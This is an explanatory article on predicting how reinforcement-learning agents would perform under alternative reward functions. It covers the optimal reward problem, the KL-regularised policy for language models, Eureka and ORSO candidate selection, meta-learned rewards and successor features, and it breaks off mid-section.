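# Predicting how an agent would perform under alternative reward functions, and choosing a reward by its predicted score

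## What it means to choose a reward function by its results

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. An agent (such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model) acts in an environment, the environment changes in response, and a reward function turns what happened into a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

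A task nearly always has several plausible reward functions. A designer who wants a robot arm to press a button could reward only the press, or could also reward moving the hand closer to the button or lining it up with the button's centre. To find the best candidate, the designer trains an agent on each and compares the agents on a separate evaluation metric, such as the share of attempts that end with the button pressed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports such a comparison in simulation. A language model wrote eight rewards for the button task, all eight passed a preliminary check, and each was used to train one policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

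Predicting performance under alternative rewards means forecasting figures like these before running the full training. The forecast for each candidate reward is its predicted score, and the designer picks the candidate with the highest predicted score.

### Two jobs for one signal

In a textbook problem, the reward both guides the agent while it learns and measures how well the agent did by the designer's standards. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates these two roles, which different functions can fill. Someone building a chess program wants it to win, but a reward for winning comes at most once a game, which gives the program very little to learn from. A further reward for taking the opponent's queen gives more frequent feedback, even though the designer doesn't care about taking queens for its own sake.

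Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into an optimisation problem. They borrowed the setting from evolution, where fitness judges an animal over its whole life while hunger, pain and curiosity steer it from moment to moment. A year later a follow-up paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the problem as a formula:

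$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate rewards. $E$ is an environment drawn at random from $P(E)$, the distribution of environments in which the agent should do well. The agent learns in $E$ with the reward $r_A$ for a lifetime, producing a history $h$ of everything it observed and did. Because chance affects both the learning and the environment, $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ is a distribution of such histories. The fitness function $F$ gives each history a single number. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs average that number over histories and environments, and $\arg\max$ picks the reward with the highest average, which is the optimal reward $r_A^{*}$.

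Later work on reward design mostly uses a shorter version, $R^{*} = \arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, where $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the procedure that trains a policy in environment $M$ on reward $R$. Here $F$ is an evaluation metric instead of fitness, and it measures something slightly different. It usually scores only the trained policy, whereas the original $F$ counts the agent's whole lifetime, including early mistakes.

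### When the goal itself makes a poor reward

Singh and colleagues tested the natural assumption that fitness itself is the best reward for maximising fitness. They simulated a creature in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another, and changed the corners from one environment to the next. Eating removes hunger for one time step, and every step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. The creature lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return to expect from each action in each situation. Each candidate reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The search covered all 3,240 candidates.

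Many of these rewards led to higher fitness than the best reward based on fitness alone. The best of them gave the creature −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty. A hungry creature therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, even though the fitness function gives thirst no weight of its own. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones had a penalty of this kind, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the creature rarely ate.

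The gap was much larger in the follow-up paper. The agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and cannot see it until it stands on it. After the agent eats the worm, a new one appears elsewhere. The agent plans with a learned model that wrongly assumes the current observation contains everything relevant about the state of the world. Over lives of 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms, while one that moved at random caught 60.5. The best reward, which gave a small weight to eating and a large one to actions the agent had not taken recently, raised the average to 408.7. The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck because its faulty model kept predicting food in places where it had once found some. Adding a reward for neglected actions got it moving again.

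Both results depend on the agent's weaknesses. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, a stable world and a learning method sure to converge would do perfectly well on a simple fitness-based reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) state the general rule in *Strong Mitigation*. If the designer's own objective is among the candidates, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well, and for an agent without limits the two do equally well, so only limited agents gain from a different reward. This is hardly a restriction in practice, since every trained agent has a finite budget and an imperfect learning method.

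Whether a reward is good depends on the agent that will use it. In an example of Sorg's, the designer values a fish at 1.0 and a worm at 0.04, but catching a fish takes a worm as bait, and the agent has to carry the worm across the grid without eating it. If the agent has up to 25,000 steps, the best reward leads it to eat worms. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward leads it to fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it, and the best reward punishes eating fish even though the designer values fish more than worms. A predicted score therefore applies only to a reward combined with a particular agent, environment and training budget, and changing the budget can change how the candidate rewards rank.

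### Scoring a policy is easier than predicting one

"How would the agent perform under a different reward?" has two meanings that people easily confuse. It can mean adding up the existing policy's rewards under the new formula, or training on the new reward to see what policy results and how well it performs.

Suppose a delivery robot has only two possible policies, a fast one and a careful one. The fast robot delivers ten parcels an hour and breaks two of them. The careful robot delivers seven and breaks none. The firm's evaluation metric is the share of customers who order again. (All the figures are invented.)

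| Policy | Reward 1: +1 per parcel | Reward 2: +1 per parcel, −3 per breakage | Customers who order again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| Careful | 7 | 7 | 85% |

The firm trained its robot on reward 1, which produced the fast robot, and is now considering reward 2. It can score the fast robot under reward 2 using only its old logs. The robot gets ten points for parcels and loses six for breakages, which leaves 4. A manager who took the drop from 10 to 4 as a forecast of what reward 2 would produce would reject the better reward. Training on reward 2 produces the careful robot, which scores 7, and 85% of its customers return. The fast robot's logs don't contain that 85% figure because the fast robot never behaved that way.

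Small changes to the reward also affect the two readings differently. Let the penalty per breakage be $p$. The fast robot's score is $10 - 2p$, which falls smoothly as $p$ grows. The outcome of training stays the same until $p$ reaches 1.5, where both policies earn 7, and then switches from one robot to the other. Real agents have an enormous number of policies in between, so the change is usually less abrupt. But real learners often miss the best policy, as the worm-hunting agent did, and then even knowing exactly which policy is optimal under reward 2 would not give the right forecast. Predicting the outcome of training requires knowing which policy the learner will reach and how that policy does on the metric.

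### Language models and the KL penalty

Language models are the one important case in which the harder reading has an exact answer, at least on paper. The model is the policy: it receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ usually comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score responses. Reward models are reliable only on text of roughly the kind they learned from, so the training also includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. In the notation of *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the quantity to maximise is

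$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

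The best possible policy follows in a few lines, here in the manner of *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective for that prompt and the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

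$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the unique optimum. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and credits it to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose the reference policy answers a question in plain prose 90% of the time and with headings 10% of the time, and the reward model gives headings 1 and prose 0. The share of answers with headings rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability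 gathers on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce.

The formula is useful for forecasting because it gives the ideal policy for a new reward without any training. However, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model, so training has to work from samples. Training may also stop short of the ideal. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the change in a model's behaviour levelled off before it reached the amount the formula implies.

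Four training algorithms come up constantly in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) improves the policy in small steps and clips the benefit of changing any action's probability too much in one update.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and rates each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) also samples several responses, and compares each with the average reward of the others.
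- DPO (direct preference optimization) uses the closed-form solution to eliminate the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

### The cost of training on every candidate

Singh, Lewis and Barto could try 3,240 rewards because simulating an agent's life in a six-by-six grid takes very little computing. According to Li, Tan and Wang (2026) in *Beyond Scripted Search*, evaluating one candidate in robotics or power-grid control takes hours, and a full search takes hundreds of hours. They found that 77% of the 684 candidates in tree searches over rewards for seven robot-hand tasks neither beat the best reward so far nor contributed to any later proposal.

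Training language models takes even more compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, and say that teams therefore test most edits to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Even at a hundred GPU-hours per candidate, testing as many candidates as in the grid would take 324,000 GPU-hours.

Searching for a better reward also uses computation that the agent could have used. In a small foraging task, Bratman and colleagues found that an agent with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better if it spent part of that time learning a reward. With more time, an ordinary agent that spent all of it on planning did better. Judging candidate rewards with less computation would shift this tradeoff and let a designer consider many more of them, although the top score among many uncertain forecasts tends to be too high.

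There are five main views of how to get a usable forecast without training fully on every candidate:

1. Train briefly on each one, compare the early results, and spend the remaining budget on the leaders.
2. Reuse policies already trained on other rewards, either by rescoring them from stored predictions of where they lead (successor features) or by combining them into a policy for the new reward.
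3. Work from logged decisions, reweighting the record of an old policy to estimate how a different one would have done.
4. Compare the reward functions themselves, on the argument that rewards which are close by a suitable measure should lead to policies of similar quality.
5. Sample responses from the current model, score them under the old and the new reward, and calculate from the difference which way training will push its behaviour.

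## Training each candidate briefly and comparing the results

Some researchers think the only way to find out what a reward function does is to train an agent with it. The outcome depends on the environment and the learning algorithm as well as the formula, so nobody can predict it from the formula alone. On this view, the way to save computation is to stop training poor candidates early.

In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 96 reward functions for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run. They trained a policy on each one five times, changing only the random seed. The best reward function led to an average task score of 10.24 and the worst to zero. Half of the 96 scored less than half as much as the best.

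Comparing a candidate with a reward already known to work doesn't help much to predict how well the candidate's policy will score. In the experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the rank correlation between a candidate's similarity to the benchmark's own reward and its policy's score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another.

### Eureka trains every candidate in full

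*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that later methods usually use as their baseline. Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs. Eureka trains a policy on each with PPO for a fixed budget, scores the policies on the evaluation metric and keeps the reward whose policy scores best.

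It then returns that reward to GPT-4 with a training log that lists the value of each reward component and the task score at regular intervals. GPT-4 uses the log to write 16 revised rewards, and the cycle runs for five rounds. One search therefore takes 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. This was feasible because their simulator runs on GPUs and speeds up training by up to a thousand times.

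Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the PPO settings had been tuned for the expert rewards. A few of the winning rewards were negatively correlated with the expert ones, so an expert who judged them without training any agents would probably have rejected them. When GPT-4 was given only the task score instead of the training log, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

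Ma and colleagues also found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32, and concluded that revision was indispensable. More recent evidence for revision is weaker. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 16 candidates on each of ten robot-arm tasks, divided into between one and sixteen rounds. The number of rounds made no difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which were harder to solve.

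Eureka is wasteful because it trains a hopeless reward as much as the eventual winner. In the tree searches by Li, Tan and Wang, most candidates led to no improvement.

### ORSO moves the budget towards the leaders

ORSO (online reward selection and policy optimization) treats the choice among candidate rewards as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and finds out how good an option is only by trying it. Here each option is a candidate reward, and trying it means briefly training a policy on that reward and then measuring the policy's task score. In a standard bandit problem, an option's average result stays the same however often it is tried, but in ORSO a reward's score changes as its policy is trained further.

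The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of candidate rewards. ORSO tries each with a random policy and discards any whose code crashes or returns infinite or undefined values.
2. Every remaining candidate gets its own untrained policy.
3. A selection rule picks one candidate.
4. ORSO trains that candidate's policy on that candidate's reward for a hundredth of a normal training run, continuing from where the policy last stopped.
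5. It scores the policy under the task reward, which is the same for all candidates.
6. It updates its records and goes back to step 3.

ORSO starts again with a new set of candidate rewards once one candidate has received a full run's worth of training. It also starts again when every candidate in a later set has fallen too far behind the best earlier policy. GPT-4 writes half of the new rewards by revising the best one so far and the other half from scratch. At the end, ORSO returns the best policy and the reward that produced it.

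A budget of five full training runs is enough for 500 bursts. The selection rule determines how to divide them among the candidates, and Zhang and colleagues tried five rules. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, picks the candidate with the best average score nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. Explore-then-commit gives every candidate five bursts and the rest to the highest-scoring one. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the average score of any candidate that has had few bursts. The other two, Exp3 and D³RB, take longer to settle on one candidate.

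### Exp3 and regret balancing

Exp3 (the exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation) gives each candidate a weight and chooses at random, favouring the heavier ones. With $K$ candidates and weights $w_i$, candidate $i$ is chosen with probability

$$p_i = (1-\eta)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\eta}{K}$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. After a burst that ends in task score $r$, Exp3 multiplies the candidate's weight by $\exp\!\big(\eta r/(p_i K)\big)$. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for unequal chances, since a good score from a rarely chosen candidate raises its weight more. The term $\eta/K$ keeps every candidate in play. With 16 candidates and $\eta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, even the worst candidate keeps a 0.6% chance at each burst, or about three bursts in 500.

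D³RB (doubling data-driven regret balancing) chooses which candidate to train by estimating each one's regret, the gap between the best achievable task score and the score obtained, summed over all of the candidate's bursts. The best achievable score isn't known in advance, so D³RB roughly estimates candidate $i$'s total regret after $n_i$ bursts as $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$. The coefficient $d_i$ starts at the same low value for every candidate. At each step, D³RB trains the candidate with the smallest estimate, so the candidates take turns while their coefficients are equal.

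After each burst, D³RB checks whether the coefficient of the candidate it has just trained is too low. Write $\bar u_i$ for the candidate's average task score so far and $m_i$ for a margin of error that shrinks with more bursts. The coefficient fails the check if

$$\bar u_i + \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}} + m_i \;<\; \max_j\,\big(\bar u_j - m_j\big)$$

The left side is the candidate's average plus every allowance in its favour, and the right side is the best average minus the margin of error. If the left side is still smaller, the method doubles the candidate's coefficient. For example, a candidate with 16 bursts and a coefficient of 1 has an estimate of 4. Doubling the coefficient raises the estimate to 8, which a rival with a coefficient of 1 reaches only after 64 bursts. The weak candidate therefore eventually gets another turn, but only after a long wait.

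### How much ORSO saved

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks. Two were simple balancing problems, two required a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run, and two required a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation. The budget was 5, 10 or 15 full training runs, and the number of candidates was 4, 8 or 16. They ran three seeds for each of the nine combinations. The baseline, which they call naive selection, gives each candidate a full run, as Eureka does.

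At budgets of 10 and above, ORSO scored higher on average than the expert-written rewards. At the largest budget, 15, its average score was 56% higher than that of naive selection. Zhang and colleagues also estimated, from the time one training iteration takes, that ORSO reached expert-level performance on one GPU in about the time naive selection needed with up to eight GPUs in parallel.

The baseline, naive selection, was at some disadvantage. Its 15 training runs were less than a fifth of the 80 in one Eureka search, and too few to cover a first round with 16 working candidates. It also lacked ORSO's check for broken code, so its first sets could contain many rewards that didn't work. Some of the 56% may come from that low-compute check rather than from the bandit.

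Among the selection rules, D³RB did best on average, with Exp3 close behind. Even epsilon-greedy and explore-then-commit beat naive selection by a wide margin, which suggests that much of the saving comes from dropping bad rewards early.

A harder test used 48 and then 96 candidates on Ant, with a budget of 15 full runs and no new rewards added during the test. Divided equally among 96 candidates, that budget gives each about 16% of a full run. D³RB consistently found an effective reward. The greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did no better than the expert reward, while Exp3 used too much of the budget on exploring. Training all 96 rewards in full showed that D³RB's picks included the best reward and those ranked fifth and eighth. This is good evidence that short runs can identify a strong reward, although it comes from one task and five seeds.

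### When early scores mislead

Brief training can favor the wrong reward, because a reward that looks good early can turn out badly. For example, the best reward for Sorg's fishing agent changed with the length of the agent's life. A designer who planned for a long life but compared the rewards after 10,000 steps would have chosen one that made the agent eat its bait. Rankings can also reverse partway through a single training run.

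Zhang and colleagues accept that early performance can be misleading, so they keep every candidate in the comparison. Exp3 never lets a candidate's chance of being selected fall to zero. Under D³RB, a neglected candidate's regret estimate stays the same while the others' estimates grow, so the algorithm eventually selects it again. If it has improved by then, it starts to receive more training.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for D³RB. With high probability, no candidate accumulates more regret than a fixed multiple of what the best candidate would accumulate by itself, plus a term for noise. But the proof assumes that, after any number of bursts, the best candidate's expected task scores add up to at least as much as any rival's, and that its average never falls. After one burst the sum is just the first score, so the best candidate can't start behind any rival. This excludes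 the case in the objection, as well as the pair of crossing curves that they draw to show why greedy selection is risky. An older bound by Dann and colleagues, who devised D³RB, doesn't require this assumption, but it becomes very loose if the best candidate starts slowly.

The method also disadvantages slow starters in two ways. D³RB judges a candidate by the average of all its scores, so a poor start still lowers the average after the policy has improved. And ORSO discards the old policies when it brings in a new set of rewards, so a slow candidate that has had only a quarter of a run when the leader finishes never gets the rest.

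None of this visibly harmed the results on Ant. But Ant's task score measures progress towards a target, so even slight improvement raises it from the first steps. On the robot-hand tasks, the score stays at zero until the object is almost in position, so early scores there may be much less informative. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the 96-candidate test on those tasks.

ORSO also needs a task score that it can compute after every burst. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) similarly notes that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot determine what counts as good performance. A task score is often easy to supply for a robot in a simulator. But the delivery firm that wants to know whether customers order again would have to wait to find out after each of the 500 bursts.

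### One gradient step, or a model of past trials

ORSO trains in bursts that are each a hundredth of a training run. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) trains for even less time, using a single update of the policy.

Their agent reads a question about a table, writes a short database query, and receives a reward of 1 if the query returns the right answer. Some queries do so by luck. Asked which nation won the most silver medals, the agent might look up the nation with the most golds, and in the example table both are the United States. A policy that learns such queries will fail on other tables. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used an auxiliary reward that distinguishes between successful queries:

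$$R_\phi = \phi^{\top} f \cdot R$$

The original reward $R$ is 0 or 1, and $f$ is a list of features of the query, such as its length and how well its names match the question. The weights $\phi$ set how much each feature counts. Choosing a reward here means choosing $\phi$, and the evaluation metric is success on questions held out from training.

The first of their two methods, MeRL (meta reward-learning), asks how the held-out result would change if the weights were slightly different. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $O_{\text{train}}$ the training objective and $\alpha$ the step size. One update, written as a step uphill, gives

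$$\theta'(\phi) = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta O_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta, R_\phi)$$

The new parameters depend on $\phi$, and so does the held-out objective $O_{\text{val}}$ of the updated policy. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi O_{\text{val}}(\pi_{\theta'}) = \nabla_{\theta'} O_{\text{val}}(\pi_{\theta'})\;\nabla_\phi\,\theta'(\phi)$$

The first factor is the effect of the policy's parameters on held-out success, and the second is the effect of the reward weights on those parameters. Their product shows which weights to raise and which to lower. MeRL changes the weights slightly in that direction, keeps the updated policy and repeats, so it tunes the reward within a single training run instead of training each candidate separately. Its horizon is very short, so it doesn't account for benefits that appear only after thousands of updates. It also requires the held-out objective to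 be differentiable.

The second method, BoRL, uses Bayesian optimisation and can work with any metric. It trains a policy on one choice of weights, measures the policy's held-out accuracy, and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the trials so far. Unlike ORSO, BoRL can then predict a score for any untried $\phi$, with an uncertainty that is smaller near weights it has already tried. It next tries the weights with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. Each trial still needs a training run, so any reduction in training comes from needing fewer trials. BoRL suits rewards that differ in a few numbers much better than programs with different structures, which have no natural common scale.

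Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of questions about tables and on a small maze with written directions, comparing each method with the same agent trained on the original reward.

| Accuracy on new problems | Original reward | BoRL | MeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 69.8% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| WikiTableQuestions | 43.3% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| WikiSQL | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

MeRL did best on all three and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, used much less computation than BoRL, but its gains on the table questions were under one percentage point. In the maze, an agent that trained only on routes that followed the directions reached 92.6%, and the learned reward closed only about a fifth of the gap to that score.

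### Cheaper searches since 2025

More recent work on rewards written by language models has mostly looked for ways to save computation before or between training runs. CARD (2025), one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* re-implements, stores successful and failed attempts from earlier rounds. It checks whether a new reward scores the successes above the failures, and doesn't train on a reward that fails this check. In the paper's benchmark, CARD used about a tenth of the simulation steps of the other methods. It performed worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest. The check doesn't explain the tenfold saving, because CARD trained only four rewards (one in each of four rounds), while the other methods trained forty (eight in each of five).

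LaRes (2025) is closer to ORSO. It trains one agent per candidate reward but pools the agents' experience, recalculating the reward for every stored step under each candidate. It uses Thompson sampling, a bandit rule, to choose which agent collects the next data. ROSKA (2025) initializes each new policy as a blend of the best earlier policy and a random one, so that training doesn't start from scratch.

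The benchmark tested a simple version of this last idea, starting each policy from the best one so far, and found no clear benefit across nine tasks. Trying many rewards in the first round and fewer later didn't help either. With 80 candidates in total, a schedule of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 came within 0.02 of the success rate from trying eight in every round. That schedule changes the number of rewards per round but not the length of each training run, so it doesn't test ORSO's idea. The benchmark doesn't include ORSO itself, so it provides no independent check of ORSO's 56% gain.

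*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to get more information from each run by splitting rewards into named components and keeping the useful ones for later rounds. The system evaluates each component by combining a language model's assessment with the correlation between the component's value and the task score during training. The paper reports results 25.2% better than strong baselines on movement tasks and 6.6% better on manipulation tasks. The system still trains a policy on every variant in every round, so it improves the results without shortening the runs.

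Some searches now use very few training runs. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style baseline in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes two rounds of two rewards, to match the training budget of the methods it is compared with. This baseline uses four training runs, whereas one of the original searches used 80. With so few candidates, a bandit has little to choose from, and the result depends mostly on how good the model's first attempts are. Their quality can still vary greatly, as it did among the eight rewards for the button-pressing task.

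## Reusing policies already trained on other rewards

One Eureka search trains 80 policies and keeps only the best. The other 79 do worse on the task, but each shows what happens in that environment when an agent behaves in a particular way. For example, one policy may make a robot run fast but waste energy, while another makes it move slowly and use less. If a new candidate reward only changes how much speed and energy matter, the designer can use these policies to predict much of how an agent would perform under it before training a new one.

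This approach suits a team that trains many agents in one environment, or many versions of one language model, because the team can then evaluate each new candidate reward with a short calculation. For robots and games, the calculation gives the value of the existing policies under the new reward and a way to combine them. For language models, a method published in 2026 predicts the policy that training on the new reward would produce.

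### Successor features

When an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, let $\phi(s,a,s')$ be a list of numbers that describe the step, such as the distance covered and the energy used. (In MeRL's formula $\phi$ stood for the weights. Here it stands for the features.) Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, considered rewards of the form $r = \phi\cdot w$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ is then

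$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\phi_t\cdot w\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\phi_t\Big]}_{\psi^{\pi}(s,a)}\cdot\, w$$

where $\phi_t$ is the feature list at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum. The remaining factor $\psi^{\pi}$ is the policy's successor features, the total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so a designer who has learned $\psi^{\pi}$ once can value the policy under any other weights with one multiplication per feature.

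Suppose the features are speed and energy use, with energy use counted as negative because using less is better. Let policy A have the invented values $\psi_A = (10, -8)$ and policy B have $\psi_B = (6, -2)$. With weights $(1, 0.5)$, A scores $10 - 4 = 6$ and B scores $6 - 1 = 5$. With weights $(1, 1)$, A scores 2 and B scores 4. If the weight on speed stays at 1, B is better whenever the weight on energy is above two thirds. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) call this kind of calculation generalised policy evaluation in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*.

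The successor features $\psi$ of a step equal the features of that step plus $\gamma$ times the successor features of the next one. Returns satisfy the same relation, so any algorithm that learns expected returns can learn $\psi$ by treating each feature as a reward. If the designer has examples of the new reward but no formula for it, they can find the weights by ordinary regression on the features.

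In the earlier delivery robot example, the features are parcels and breakages. If a previous project had produced a careful robot, the firm could have seen immediately from that robot's totals that it was the better one under reward 2, and could have measured its repeat-order rate directly. How useful old policies are for evaluating a new reward depends on how varied they are.

### Generalised policy improvement

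Barreto and colleagues also showed how to build a new policy from a library of old ones. In each state, the agent looks up what every old policy would earn after each possible action, under the new reward, and takes the action with the highest figure:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\,\max_i\, Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

This is generalised policy improvement. If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best old policy from every starting point. Errors of up to $\epsilon$ in the values weaken this guarantee by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The combined policy can also do strictly better than all the old ones. For example, if one old policy collects apples, another collects oranges and the new reward counts both, the agent can follow the apple policy until the apples run out and then switch to the orange policy.

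However, the guarantee says nothing about how well new training would do. Add a third policy, C, that nobody has trained yet:

| Policy | Speed | Energy | Value at weights (1, 0.5) | Value at weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| C (untrained) | 8.5 | −4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

A designer with only A and B can count on a score of 6 at the first set of weights, though training could reach 6.5. Generalised policy improvement might find C's behaviour by switching between A and B, but it could miss that behaviour because it values each action as if the agent would follow a single old policy from then on. It therefore undervalues routes that earn reward only if the agent keeps switching. Training could also end below 6. The worm-hunting agent that got stuck would have done much better with an old policy that moved at random. So the calculation gives a minimum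 for what the agent can achieve, but a newly trained agent may score above or below it.

A further theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the optimal one:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the new weight vector, $w_j$ are the weight vectors used to train the old policies, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the feature vector. The shortfall is small if some old reward was close to the new one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, exact values, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100. An old reward at distance 0.1 then limits the shortfall to 20. At distance 0.5 the limit is uninformative because it equals that maximum of 100.

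In practice the combined policies do better than these worst cases. Barreto and colleagues simulated a building with four rooms, where an agent picked up three kinds of objects on its way to a goal. They changed the value of each kind every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as one using another method that also reused old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. All the agents kept learning during each task, so the result reflects both a better start and faster learning.

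A test with a simulated two-jointed arm is closer to forecasting. Training the arm to reach four of twelve targets also improved its performance on the other eight. The features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the experimenters had described the unseen rewards in advance. A designer with a fixed list of candidate rewards can do the same, but a reward added later may depend on something that no feature records.

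With a large enough library, the guaranteed minimum equals the optimum. Alegre and colleagues gave an algorithm that chooses which weights to train on next until the library is a convex coverage set, which includes an optimal policy for every choice of weights. In the example, C would have to be in it. The designer could then look up the best policy for any candidate reward and see its speed and energy. But Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the number of policies in such a set often grows exponentially with the number of features. They instead train fewer base policies, plus one that changes the weights from state to state, and prove that the combination is still optimal for every linear reward.

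An evaluation metric may not be a weighted sum of features. *π2vec* (2024) describes each policy by its successor features, which it computes from recorded runs using a pretrained model to represent the states. It then fits a linear regression on these features to predict the performance of policies left out of the fit. The delivery firm could similarly use data from its old robots to fit a regression that predicts repeat orders from parcels and breakages. It could then predict the score of any policy with known feature totals, but it would still need to know which policy a new reward would produce.

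### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the right features before the new reward is given, whereas forward-backward representations learn the features from data. They start from the successor measure $M^{\pi}(s,a,s^{+})$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $s^{+}$ by an agent that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Multiplying the visits to each state by the reward there and summing over states gives the value of the policy under any reward.

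The difficulty is size, since a full table would need a number for every starting state, action and later state, and a separate table for every policy. The method approximates the whole collection with two neural networks, $F$ and $B$, that each output $d$ numbers:

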